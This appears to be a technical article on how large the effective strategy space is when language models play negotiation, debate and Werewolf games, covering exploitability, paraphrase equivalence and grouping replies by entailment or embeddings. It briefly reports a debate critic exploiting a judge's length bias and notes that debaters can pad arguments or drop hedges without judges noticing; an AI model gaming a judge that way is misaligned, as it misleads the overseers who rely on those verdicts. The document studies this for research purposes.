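# Measuring the effective strategy space of natural-language games played by language models

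## Games whose moves are sentences, and how large they are on paper

In a natural-language game, at least some of the moves are free text. For example, two traders haggle over a price, two debaters argue before a judge, or a group of players discusses which of them to vote out. Large language models, programs that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, now play such games, both as a test of their skill and as a form of training. On each turn, a player sends one message, called an utterance, which can be any string. If every different string counts as a different move, the player has an astronomically large set of strategies, called the nominal strategy space.

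Much of the size of a natural-language game's strategy space comes from wording. "I can't go above 80" and "80 is my limit" usually have the same effect in a negotiation, so knowing both phrases gives a player hardly any more options than knowing one. The effective strategy space is what remains after merging interchangeable strategies, and its size depends on the rule for merging them. Judging how thoroughly a model has learned a game, or how badly a clever opponent could beat it, requires some estimate of the effective space's size.

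### Three games played in words

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) set up haggling as a game between a buyer and a seller of a single item. The buyer has a private limit b, the most it will pay, and the seller has a private limit s, the least it will accept. If they agree on a price p, the buyer earns b − p and the seller earns p − s. If they don't agree, both earn nothing. For example, if b is 100 and s is 60, a price of 75 earns the buyer 25 and the seller 15.

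The two sides can write whatever they like to each other, but a price becomes an offer only when a player submits it through a separate command. Bergemann and colleagues separated offers from messages because in open dialogue it is often unclear whether a price is a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Anyone counting the moves in a conversation has the same difficulty, because they must first decide which sentences are offers.

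In a judged debate, the payoff depends on the text. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, had one model write a solution to a mathematics problem and then critique it in a second role. A weaker model, acting as judge, read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was right. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In early runs without a word limit, the critic's messages grew much longer and the critic won on almost all problems, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Kenton and colleagues then capped critiques at between 50 and 150 words. Length alone can therefore change the payoff, so two critiques that make the same point may earn different payoffs.

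Werewolf is a party game of hidden roles, in which a few players who know one another's roles face a majority who know only their own. The version in *The Stackelberg Speaker* (2025) has two werewolves, three villagers, a seer, who may check one player's role each night, and a guardian, who may protect one player. Each night the werewolves choose a victim. Each day every survivor speaks once, and then all vote at the same time on whom to remove. The werewolves win when they make up at least half of the surviving players. The version in *Game Arena* (2026), a platform for testing models against one another, has eight players, who vote in sequence. Under both sets of rules, a speech affects the game only by influencing later votes and night choices.

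### Strategies, best responses and exploitability

Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers*, showed how to write a conversation in the standard notation for games that unfold over several turns. The players are those who make choices, such as the buyer and the seller. An extra player, chance, makes the random draws, such as dealing the roles in Werewolf. A history is the full sequence of moves so far, including hidden ones. In Werewolf, it covers the roles, the victim and the speeches. An information set is the set of histories that a player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. For example, the information set of a villager who has just heard a confident speech contains histories in which the speaker is a werewolf and histories in which the speaker is not. A payoff is the number a player receives at the end, like the buyer's 25.

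A pure strategy fixes one move for every information set the player could face. "Bet with a king, check with anything else, and fold to a bet unless I hold the king" is a pure strategy for a simple card game. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, such as tossing a coin before the game to choose between two of them. A policy gives the probability of each move at each information set, for example bluffing with the worst card one time in three. A language model with its prompt is a policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible reply to the conversation so far.

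A two-player game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Rock-paper-scissors is zero-sum when a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. The debate run by Kenton and colleagues divides a fixed total of 1, so subtracting half a point from each side's score makes it zero-sum without changing how anyone should play. Haggling is not zero-sum, because both sides lose out when a negotiation fails. In the example above, they would together forgo a possible gain of 40.

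A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own policy. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, both players choose each gesture a third of the time. Suppose one player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter each. A best response, the policy that earns most against a given fixed policy, is to always play paper. It wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, for an average of 0.25 if a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. A policy's exploitability is how much more a best response earns against it than the value of the game, which is what each player earns at equilibrium. That value is 0 here, so the rock-heavy policy has an exploitability of 0.25.

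NashConv extends the idea to all players at once. *OpenSpiel* (2019), a software library for research on games, defines it as the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response:

NashConv(π) = Σᵢ [ max over π′ᵢ of uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π) ]

Here π is the set of policies in play, uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, and π₋ᵢ is the other players' policies. If both players favour rock in the proportions above, each earns 0 but could earn 0.25, so NashConv is 0.5. *OpenSpiel* divides this by the number of players and reports the result, 0.25, as exploitability.

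Published figures do not all use the same baseline. *Computing Approximate Equilibria in Sequential Adversarial Games by Exploitability Descent* (2019) measures the opponent's gain over their current payoff rather than over the value of the game. An opponent who already plays paper against the rock-heavy player can gain nothing more, so this measure is 0 even though the rock-heavy policy is as weak as before. Below, exploitability in a two-player zero-sum game means the opponent's gain over the game's value.

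### Self-play in SPIRAL

Self-play means training or testing a model against copies or earlier versions of itself. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Simple Negotiation. In Kuhn poker, two players each get one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king, and then play a single round of betting. In Simple Negotiation, the players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold tokens, which they value differently, and each tries to raise the value of its own holdings.

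One model plays both seats, with a prompt assigning its role, and training updates all of its weights using the turns from both sides. The reward comes only at the end of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw), so nobody has to grade individual messages. Some seats are better than others (moving first helps in tic-tac-toe), so the method subtracts the seat's running average reward in that game from each result before updating the model. When Liu and colleagues left this correction out, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing.

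The main goal of the training was better general reasoning rather than better play. Training on all three games raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%.

SPIRAL treats a complete reply, which may run to 8,192 tokens, as a single action, and a program then extracts the playable move from it. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens could write about 10^38,494 different replies of the full length. In Kuhn poker, however, a player only ever chooses between two moves, either "check" and "bet" or "fold" and "call", so every legal reply is read as one of those two. The game's designers supplied the exact rule for which replies count as the same move. Speeches in Werewolf and critiques in a debate can't be sorted into a short, predefined list of moves in this way.

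### Four sizes of one game

People use "the size of a game" for at least four quantities, all of which can be worked out by hand for Kuhn poker. A player has 2 moves per turn. There are 6 ways to deal two of the three cards, and each deal has 4 points at which someone may have to act, so there are 24 histories with a decision pending. Because neither player sees the other's card, these histories pair up into 12 information sets, 6 for each player. A pure strategy picks one of 2 moves at each of a player's 6 information sets, so each player has 2^6 = 64 pure strategies. A first player who bets at once never has to answer a bet, so strategies that differ only in that answer lead to identical play. Counting those as one strategy leaves the first player with 27.

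Johanson (2013), in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*, counted the positions in heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form with fixed bet sizes. The game has about 3.2 × 10^17 game states, which are histories as known to an onlooker who sees every card, and about 3.2 × 10^14 information sets. For each round, Johanson multiplied the number of possible card combinations by the number of betting sequences that lead to a decision. In the first round, a player can hold any of 1,326 hands in 8 betting situations, which makes 10,608 information sets. Many hands differ only in which suit is which. Merging them reduces the 1,326 hands to 169 and the whole game to 1.38 × 10^13 information sets, and the smaller game is strategically equivalent to the original.

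Now let a move be a message of 20 tokens, some fifteen English words, from a vocabulary of 50,000. Each position in the message can hold any of the 50,000 tokens, so the number of messages is

50,000^20 = 5^20 × 10^80 ≈ 9.5 × 10^93,

or about 10^94. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish does not make the count manageable. If only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 10^20 messages, several hundred times the number of game states in limit hold'em.

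The table compares the two card games with the smallest possible conversation, in which one player sends a 20-token message and the other sends one back. It includes only histories at which a player must act.

| | Kuhn poker | Heads-up limit hold'em | One message each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves per turn | 2 | 2 or 3 | about 10^94 |
| Histories | 24 | 3.2 × 10^17 | about 10^94 |
| Information sets | 12 | 3.2 × 10^14 | about 10^94 |
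| Pure strategies per player | 64 | a number with tens of trillions of digits | for the second speaker, a number with about 9 × 10^95 digits |

The last row grows so fast because a pure strategy for the second speaker must specify a reply to each of the 10^94 possible openings. This row is the "strategy space" in the strict sense. Counting the different messages a model produced gives information only about the first row.

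Large counts can also come from a small change to a game. In 2010, a yearly competition for poker programs changed its no-limit game, in which players choose their own bet sizes, from stakes of $1 and $2 with $400 per player to stakes of $50 and $100 with $20,000 per player. The ratio of money to stakes stayed at 200 to 1, but bets could still be any whole number of dollars, so players had up to 20,000 bet sizes instead of at most a few hundred. By Johanson's count, the number of game states rose from 1.4 × 10^51 to 6.3 × 10^164. Johanson saw little benefit in a program distinguishing a $99 bet from a $101 bet when the stack is $20,000. Natural language has many more moves that differ this little. An exchange of just two 20-token messages has about 10^188 possible versions, more than the larger poker count.

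Werewolf has far more possible discussions than possible combinations of votes. If six players survive the first night and each gives a 20-token speech, there are about 10^564 possible discussions. Each player then votes for one of the five others or abstains, so there are only 6^6 = 46,656 possible combinations of votes. More than 46,656 discussions may matter, because two speeches can shift the chances of the same votes by different amounts, and players remember on the second day what they heard on the first. Still, the gap is so wide that the string count is a poor guide to how much there is to learn.

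### Why the effective size matters

The size of a game helps us judge how much of it a training run covered. The main SPIRAL runs lasted 400 steps with 128 samples per step, or 51,200 samples of play. That is enough to visit every information set in Kuhn poker many times if a move is a check or a bet. But if every distinct string counts as a separate move, the same samples cover almost none of the game, and no feasible run would cover much more. The claim that a model has "explored" a negotiation is therefore meaningless unless it specifies what counts as a separate move.

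Diversity of play raises the same problem, since a model that issues one threat in two hundred wordings looks varied to a program that compares strings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem with whole games in *GameSmith*. They had a language model write new games for self-play and expanded each into variants, 336 in all. Of these, 173 are re-encodings, which change the text but not the game, such as tic-tac-toe with different marks or a different way of naming the squares. Li and colleagues count these separately from the 163 variants that change the rules or the board size, and they pool results across a game's encodings when estimating a model's expected performance in it. They also point out that the model reads text and has to learn from examples that the encodings are equivalent. A model can therefore play the same game differently when its description changes.

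The effective size matters most for claims that a policy is hard to exploit, but much of the evidence on language-model players consists of win rates against chosen opponents. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on three social games and raised its win rate against a much larger one from 33% to 81%. On three games it had not trained on, its win rate rose from 39% to 54%. The model became more skilled, but these results don't show how it would fare against an opponent that looked for its weaknesses. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) explains that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle players that exploit one opponent's quirks and are themselves easy to beat.

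In SPIRAL, a model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning none of its games against that opponent to winning 62.5%. Liu and colleagues read this as a sign that the model had learned to exploit that opponent. The self-play model won between 50% and 52% of its games against a slightly earlier version of itself throughout training. Its win rate would stay near 50% whether both versions were excellent players or shared the same blind spot.

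Exploitability avoids this by searching over all possible opponents. A computer can do this search exactly in a small game, and by 2013 researchers could do it even for limit hold'em. Nobody can do it with 10^94 messages per turn, so researchers search over a shorter list. Gemp and colleagues gave their debaters three styles of argument, appeals to logic, to character and to emotion, and computed a near-equilibrium mix of them. Average NashConv was only 0.024 on debates scored 0 or 1, but it counted only the gains from switching to another style on the list or to the model's uninstructed way of arguing. It doesn't limit what a debater could gain with a sentence of its own choosing. In their fruit-trading game, Gemp and colleagues started with the instructions "calm", "assertive", "submissive" and "any" and computed an equilibrium. They then sampled new instructions to look for a better reply,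 and the first one they added was "angry".

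## When two sentences count as the same move

"I can't go above 80" and "80 is my limit" mean the same thing, but they are interchangeable in a game only if they also lead to the same payoffs. That depends on who reads them. With records of a few hundred negotiations, a researcher can show at most that the payoffs are close. Two sentences can therefore be counted as the same move if they have the same meaning, the same payoffs or similar payoffs, and these three criteria can give different numbers of moves.

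### Merging strategies in games without words

Game theorists merged strategies long before anyone studied games played in text. Suppose one player moves on turns one and three, an opponent moves on turn two, and every turn offers three moves. On turn three, the first player may face any of 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of opening and reply, so counting turn one, the player has 10 information sets. A pure strategy specifies one of three moves at each, which gives 3^10 = 59,049 pure strategies.

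As in Kuhn poker, many of these strategies lead to identical play. A player who opens with move A never reaches the six turn-three situations that follow the other two openings, so plans for those six make no difference. Merging the strategies that differ only in such plans gives the reduced normal form. It has 81 strategies, because each of the 3 openings can be combined with 3^3 = 27 plans for answering the three possible replies. Each one replaces 3^6 = 729 of the original strategies.

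Poker researchers also merged situations that a player can tell apart. Sandholm (2015), in *Abstraction for Solving Large Incomplete-Information Games*, describes game abstraction as restricting players' strategies, either by grouping situations so that a player must act the same way in all of them or by removing some of the available actions. An abstraction is lossless if an equilibrium of the smaller game is still an equilibrium when translated back to the original game.

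In Texas hold'em, hands that differ only in how the suits are named can be merged without loss, because swapping hearts and spades throughout a deal never changes who wins. Fu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome-Based Imperfect-Recall*, give 25,989,600 combinations of a player's two cards and the first three shared cards, which this merging reduces to 1,286,792. The four suits can be renamed in 24 ways, but the reduction is only about 20-fold because some renamings leave a hand unchanged.

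Gilpin and Sandholm (2007) wrote an algorithm, GameShrink, that finds such mergers automatically, and proved that any Nash equilibrium of the shrunken game converts easily into one of the original. GameShrink searches a tree of the possible deals. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) explains that it can ignore the betting because betting in poker follows the same pattern whatever the cards. Lossless merging made it possible to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a small poker game with 3.1 billion nodes in its game tree. Larger games are usually still too big to solve after lossless merging, so researchers also merge situations that are only similar.

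### Three relations between utterances

Let a and b be two utterances that a player could send at the same information set. They are paraphrase equivalent, regardless of payoffs, if they use different words to make the same claims, offers and requests about the same people with the same degree of certainty.

For the other two relations, write uⱼ(a, π) for player j's expected payoff when the sender uses a and then carries on as planned, while everyone else follows the policies π. The utterances are strategically equivalent if, for every player j and every π,

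uⱼ(a, π) = uⱼ(b, π).

They are equivalent within a tolerance ε if, for every j and every π,

|uⱼ(a, π) − uⱼ(b, π)| ≤ ε.

The "every π" condition is hard to meet when somebody reads the message before acting. A seller could have a policy of accepting any offer that comes with the word "limit" and walking away from all others. Against that seller, "80 is my limit" gets a deal and "I can't go above 80" gets nothing. A policy like this exists for any two strings that a reader can tell apart, as long as the reader still has a choice that affects the payoff. Allowing a small difference in payoff doesn't help, because the difference can be as large as the value of the whole deal. Two different strings are strictly equivalent only when nobody can react to the difference, for instance because a program passes on only the extracted move.

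Suits also fail this condition, because an opponent could fold whenever a heart appears. Lossless abstraction avoids this problem by requiring only that the game stay the same after a consistent renaming. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) states a condition of this kind for two descriptions of one game. A one-to-one relabelling of each player's actions must turn one description into the other while keeping the payoffs for every combination of actions the same.

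But renaming merges too many moves when applied to conversation. The written rules of Werewolf don't cover the content of speeches, so they stay the same if "P2 is a werewolf" and "P3 is a werewolf" swap places. By that standard all speeches would be one move, and the villagers could not share what they know. The speeches differ only because the players share a language. The workable alternative is to replace "every π" with a named set of opponents, such as particular models and judges. The experiments on wording below all do this, and their results hold only for the readers they tested.

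### Chains of near-paraphrases

Closeness, unlike strict equality, is not transitive: a can be close to b, and b to c, without a being close to c. Suppose a buyer's expected gain against some seller is 10 with "I'd rather not go above 80", 11 with "I don't want to go above 80", 12 with "I can't go above 80" and 13 with "I won't go above 80, and I'll leave if you ask again". With a tolerance of 1, each sentence is equivalent to the next, but the first and last differ by 3.

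The number of distinct moves can depend on the grouping rule, even when the payoffs and the tolerance stay the same. Suppose four sentences have payoffs of 10, 11, 12 and 13, and two sentences are linked if their payoffs differ by at most ε = 1. If linked sentences always share a class, all four count as one move. If all members of a class must be within 1 of one another, there are two moves (10 with 11, and 12 with 13), or three if the grouping starts by pairing 11 with 12. Under the first rule, a chain of n sentences can join moves whose payoffs differ by as much as (n − 1)ε.

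Long chains are easy to build in language because a series of small edits can turn any sentence into any other. A small edit also doesn't guarantee a small change in payoff. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) points out that changing two words can alter the correct verdict on a claim, while rewriting a whole paragraph may not. For example, the claim that a method improves performance "in this basin" is much weaker than the claim that it does so "in all basins". A threshold on the number of changed words therefore can't define the classes. Programs that group sentences by entailment or similarity of meaning also need a rule for handling chains.

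### Rock-paper-scissors in words

Suppose two players play a round of rock-paper-scissors by typing their moves at the same time. A program accepts five strings: "rock", "stone", "I play rock", "paper" and "scissors". It counts the first three as rock, and neither player makes any further choices after typing. The three rock strings are therefore strategically equivalent in the strict sense.

A policy that picks each of the five strings a fifth of the time has the highest entropy possible for five strings, log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. Entropy is a measure of unpredictability equal to −Σ p log₂ p. But the policy plays rock 60% of the time. An opponent who always plays paper wins 60% of rounds, loses 20% and ties the rest, so the policy loses an average of 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 per round. That is more than the 0.25 lost by the policy that played rock half the time.

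| Policy | Entropy of strings (bits) | Entropy of moves (bits) | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the five strings equally often | 2.32 | 1.37 | 0.4 |
| Each move a third of the time, rock strings used equally | 2.11 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Each move a third of the time, rock always as "rock" | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
| Only the three rock strings, used equally | 1.58 | 0 | 1 |

The last two policies have the same string entropy, yet one cannot be beaten on average and the other loses every round to paper. Training that rewarded string entropy would even pull a player away from equilibrium and towards playing rock 60% of the time. Move entropy distinguishes the two policies better, but only because the program's rule determines which strings count as the same move. High move entropy does not guarantee safe play in general, since many games have equilibria in which players choose some moves far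 more often than others.

### When rewording changes the decisions of other players

Paraphrases can earn different payoffs if readers react to tone, length or vocabulary. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in seven-player Werewolf. In this version, a model first chooses a structured act, such as recommending that player 2 vote to execute player 1, and then writes it as a sentence. The other players see only the sentence, so the researchers could reword it while holding the act fixed. One accusation was "P1's only real move was to shut down the Seer's info" in simple language and "his sole substantive contribution was to stifle the Seer's information" in richer language. The researchers used automatic checks to look for changes to the players named, the action, its target and the reasons in each rewrite.

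The researchers played 30 games, saved each at the start of every day, and replayed the days with one speaker's messages reworded. They also replayed the days with nothing reworded, because the DeepSeek model they used can answer the same prompt differently each time. Even then, 14.2% of the other players' votes differed from those in the original games. Simple wording changed more votes than a neutral paraphrase did, by 4.2 percentage points, and so did rich wording, by 3.9 points. Neither difference was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for their 15 comparisons. Players' ratings of the speaker's reliability, on a scale of 1 to 10, barely changed.

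These paraphrases have equivalent effects on trust, within a small tolerance. Their effect on votes is less certain, since the uncorrected 95% interval for simple wording runs from 1.3 to 7.3 points. But a changed vote doesn't necessarily change the payoff, and the speaker's chance of being executed stayed the same. Each replay covered only one day, so the experiment does not show whether small effects build up over a game. A second experiment compared blunt with friendly wording and found no effect on votes.

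The same study shows how hard it is to establish that two sentences mean the same thing. Two researchers judged rewrites in four styles of politeness. They largely agreed on the style but hardly at all on whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Their agreement on meaning was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Indirect rewrites did worst, with both researchers thinking the meaning had survived in only 8% of them. In one, a remark that a player "looks like a wolf protecting the partner who vouched for him" became "I'll leave it to everyone else to decide what that pattern usually means". The team left the indirect style out of the replays.

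Changing the language of a whole negotiation has clearer effects. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Acceptance rates were 92–93% in English and significantly lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, and opening offers were lowest in Punjabi. Empty praise can also matter. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), five models chose between software tools by reading their descriptions. All five favoured tools described in sales language over those described neutrally, although praise such as "world-class" makes no checkable claim.

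### When rewording changes a judge's verdict

In a judged debate the verdict is the payoff, so any bias in the judge affects which arguments count as the same move. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, gave seven model judges pairs of answers, one of which contained a planted error. They then padded the flawed answer to about twice its length without changing its meaning. On a hard subset of items that at least one judge had got wrong, they measured how often each judge picked the right answer both times, with and without the padding. The best and worst judges were 74 points apart. Padding doesn't explain the whole gap, because a judge that was wrong both times also failed the test. Still, padding a bad argument may help a debater with one judge but not another.

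Other judges seem unaffected by wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), judges had to identify the step at which a piece of work went wrong. GPT-4.1's accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% after another model reworded the reasoning at the faulty step. Rewording the step before it, as a control, gave 59.3%. Neither change was distinguishable from chance. Steady accuracy doesn't prove that wording has no effect, though, because some verdicts may change from right to wrong while others change from wrong to right.

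Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, avoided that problem by comparing verdicts item by item. They reworded the judge's instructions rather than the text it was judging, for example asking whether a statement was "accurate" instead of "factually correct". For each of 25 judges, they measured how often the two instructions led to the same verdict, and compared this with how often the judge agreed with itself when given the same instruction twice. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. The drop was 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses, the task most like judging a debate. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found large drops on ratings. When five judges rated four qualities of a dialogue, rewording lowered their average agreement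 by 0.49 to 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

In a debate, the judge's instructions are part of the rules rather than a player's move. Rewording them can change the payoff of every argument, and therefore which arguments are equivalent. A list of move classes made under one set of instructions may need redoing under another.

### When different meanings earn the same payoff

Sentences with quite different meanings can also be the same move. For example, once a buyer and seller have agreed on a price and the game is over, neither "thank you" nor "you robbed me" can change the payoffs. A program that groups sentences by meaning would count them as two moves.

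A message can also be irrelevant because sensible players would ignore it. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns a player more whatever the other does. Promises made beforehand aren't binding, so players who care only about their own payoffs should defect after any message. In theory, all messages therefore form a single class.

In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), language models instructed to be selfish cooperated more when both players could exchange messages in natural language, but not when they could exchange numbers. Treating all messages as the same move would be right against a perfectly self-interested opponent, but it would miss something that works on these models, so anyone trying to exploit them would want to keep the messages separate.

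Two different claims can count as the same move if the judge fails to detect the difference. Chen and colleagues edited scientific claims and tested whether judges could tell when a claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits changed the correct verdict, and others were harmless. They set each judge's cut-off so that it kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits. Seven judges then kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits that called for a change. They were better at detecting when an edit made a claim cover more cases than when it made the claim sound more certain. With such a judge, a debater can often drop a "may" or an "in some conditions" without changing the verdict.

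A judge that gives the same verdict on everything passes every test that uses only paraphrases, and every argument put to it has the same payoff. Testing whether two utterances are the same move therefore also requires checking that the reader responds differently when the meaning changes.

### Debate prompts with nearly the same opening

The two failures are hard to tell apart in published ratings. In *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025) evolved prompts for debaters over 20 generations, starting with 35 short prompts in seven families, such as rationality, authority and deception. Two copies of a model, each with its own prompt, argued for opposing answers to a question about a story that the judge had not seen. After each tournament, the researchers dropped the lower-rated half of each family, except in a family of deliberately inept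 prompts, where they dropped the higher-rated half. They then had a model write new prompts based on the survivors.

Ratings used the Elo system from chess, in which the predicted chance that prompt A beats prompt B is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

An appendix lists the deception family's prompts at every fifth generation. The early prompts were a few words long. By generation 5, most were long instructions that begin by telling the debater to establish its expertise, and by generation 20 all five were. The long prompts' ratings range from 566 to 663, which predicts that the highest-rated prompt would beat the lowest-rated one 64% of the time. This gap would look like strong evidence that tiny changes in wording matter if the prompts consisted only of their openings.

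| Generation | Ratings of the long "expertise" prompts | Rating of "You try to manipulate" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none yet | 485 |
| 5 | 566–623 | 586 |
| 10 | 605–620 | 622 |
| 15 | 619–645 | 628 |
| 20 | 614–663 | no longer listed |

Much of the range from 566 to 663 comes from comparing different generations. The prompt "You try to manipulate" gained 142 points between generations 0 and 15, although its wording stayed the same. An Elo rating is relative to the other players in the pool, and the pool changed. The inept family, for instance, got steadily worse, which gave the other prompts easier opponents. Only ratings from the same generation are comparable. In generation 20 they span 49 points, which predicts a 57% win rate for the top prompt over the bottom one.

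The rest of the prompt could explain those 49 points. The appendix prints only the first sentences of each prompt, but the instructions allowed up to 200 words, so two prompts that both begin with expertise might go on to recommend quite different tactics. Reedi and colleagues kept the families separate to preserve variety between them, but the method doesn't stop prompts within a family from becoming near-copies or drifting apart.

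Rating noise could also explain the gap. A tournament of 35 prompts has six rounds, and each pair debates every question four times to cover both assignments of sides and both speaking orders, so each prompt has about 24 debates per question. If each debate were an independent coin toss, five equally good prompts would end up about 95 points apart on average with 3 questions, 52 points apart with 10, and 17 points apart with 100. Reedi and colleagues ran versions with 3, 5, 10 and 100 questions but do not specify in the appendix which one the example comes from. Their ratings use the judge's probabilities rather than plain wins and losses, which should reduce the noise somewhat. But individual verdicts can be very unstable. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's verdict flipped in 0% to 46% of repeated comparisons, depending on the question.

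The wording of the openings is the least convincing explanation. In generation 10, the four-word "You try to manipulate" was rated higher than all four long prompts, so even a very large change in wording had little effect on the rating. A direct test would enter the same prompt twice under different names to measure the noise, and add a paraphrase of the full prompt to measure the effect of wording. Elo ratings can also shift when near-copies join the pool, so the test would need to keep the other entrants fixed.

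## Grouping sentences by meaning

Suppose a seller has asked 90 for an item, and a language model playing the buyer has to reply. To list the buyer's moves, a researcher can have the model reply many times and group the replies that mean the same thing into one move class. Any later reply goes into the class it matches. Researchers developed this procedure to detect when a model is making up its answers to factual questions. It counts "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" as one answer, but "Paris", "Rome" and "London" as three, which can be a sign that the model is making up its answers. Most of the evidence on how well the grouping works therefore comes from short factual answers rather than from games.

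### Sampling the replies

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely words more often, so its answers vary more. But Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, found that many answers were nonsense at a temperature of 1.5. Their program for deciding whether two answers meant the same thing was right only 61% of the time on those answers, compared with more than 92% at lower temperatures.

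Researchers can also ask the model for variety. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) had a model write three candidate speeches for each turn and asked for each new one to be "strategically different" from those before it. This can produce rarer moves, but the sample no longer shows how often the model would make each move without the request.

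### Bidirectional entailment

One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same class if each entails the other. Their program put the question before each answer and passed the text to DeBERTa, a small language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The question matters because "Paris" alone doesn't state anything. In bargaining, "80, then" accepts a seller's offer of 80 but rejects an offer of 90, so the comparison must include the preceding conversation. The researcher has to choose the entailment model, the amount of context and the strictness of the test.

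Kuhn and colleagues hand-labelled 300 examples from each of two question sets, and the program agreed with about 93% of the labels on one set and 95% on the other. The program is less reliable when answers differ in length. In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) paired the shortest correct answer to a question with the longest, such as "Charles Darwin" with a full sentence that also gives the year of his book. Across 1,000 pairs, the average probability of entailment was only 0.29, because a short answer doesn't entail the extra detail in a long one.

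Requiring two sentences to entail each other can also separate sentences that give the same answer when one includes a denial. *SINdex* (2025) gives the example of "It is not Earth, it's Saturn", which entails "The answer is Saturn" but is not entailed by it. The same test would count "80 is my limit" and "80 is my limit, I'm a student" as two moves.

For facts in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, which merges two answers if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. In bargaining, this rule could merge "I'll pay 80" with "I'll pay 80 if you deliver it", because a buyer who will pay 80 unconditionally will also pay it with delivery. The strict rule keeps these offers separate, but it can also separate answers that differ only in unimportant details. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, it put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different classes,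 although the question probably didn't require an exact date. But in a negotiation, a similar difference between "this month" and "by Friday" could determine whether there is a deal.

Entailment is also hard to apply to messages that aren't statements. "Would you take 80?" is neither true nor false, so it is unclear what it entails. Long messages may also agree only in part. For paragraph-length biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had a model split the text into separate claims, then compared answers about one claim at a time. If a message names a price, offers to pay today and threatens to leave, a researcher could likewise split it into those three parts.

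### How the order of comparison changes the count

Kuhn and colleagues compared each new answer only with the first member of each existing class, which saves time. They acknowledge that the program's matches are not strictly transitive, so the classes can depend on the order of the answers, but they saw no noticeable problem in their own data.

The number of classes can depend on the order in which replies arrive. The first three sentences of the earlier chain are "I'd rather not go above 80", "I don't want to go above 80" and "I can't go above 80". Suppose a program matches two sentences only if they are next to each other in the chain. If the replies arrive from mildest to firmest, the second joins the first, but the third doesn't match the first and starts a new class, so the count is two. If "I don't want to go above 80" arrives first, both of the others join it, and the count is one.

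*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) describes a rule under which a claim joins a class if it matches any member. A separate step then breaks up large classes. Before that step, the three sentences form one class if they are processed from mildest to firmest, but two if "I don't want to go above 80" comes last. *VISTA* (2026) and *HEDGE* (2025) put all sentences linked by a chain of matches into one class. The order then doesn't matter, but a single wrong match can join two large classes.

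### Embeddings

An embedding model turns each message into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is cosine similarity, which is 1 if two vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Using embeddings takes much less computation than testing entailment, because an embedding model processes each message only once, while testing entailment among 1,000 messages means checking 499,500 pairs in both directions.

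Cosine similarity often reflects the topic of a message more than its claim. Hoche and colleagues had a model change the key fact in 1,000 correct answers, for example replacing Charles Darwin with Alfred Wallace. The original and altered answers had an average similarity of 0.91. Full-sentence answers and their short equivalents, such as "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris", averaged only 0.36. With the encoder used in these tests, a threshold low enough to merge most of the equivalent answers would also merge most of the contradictory ones.

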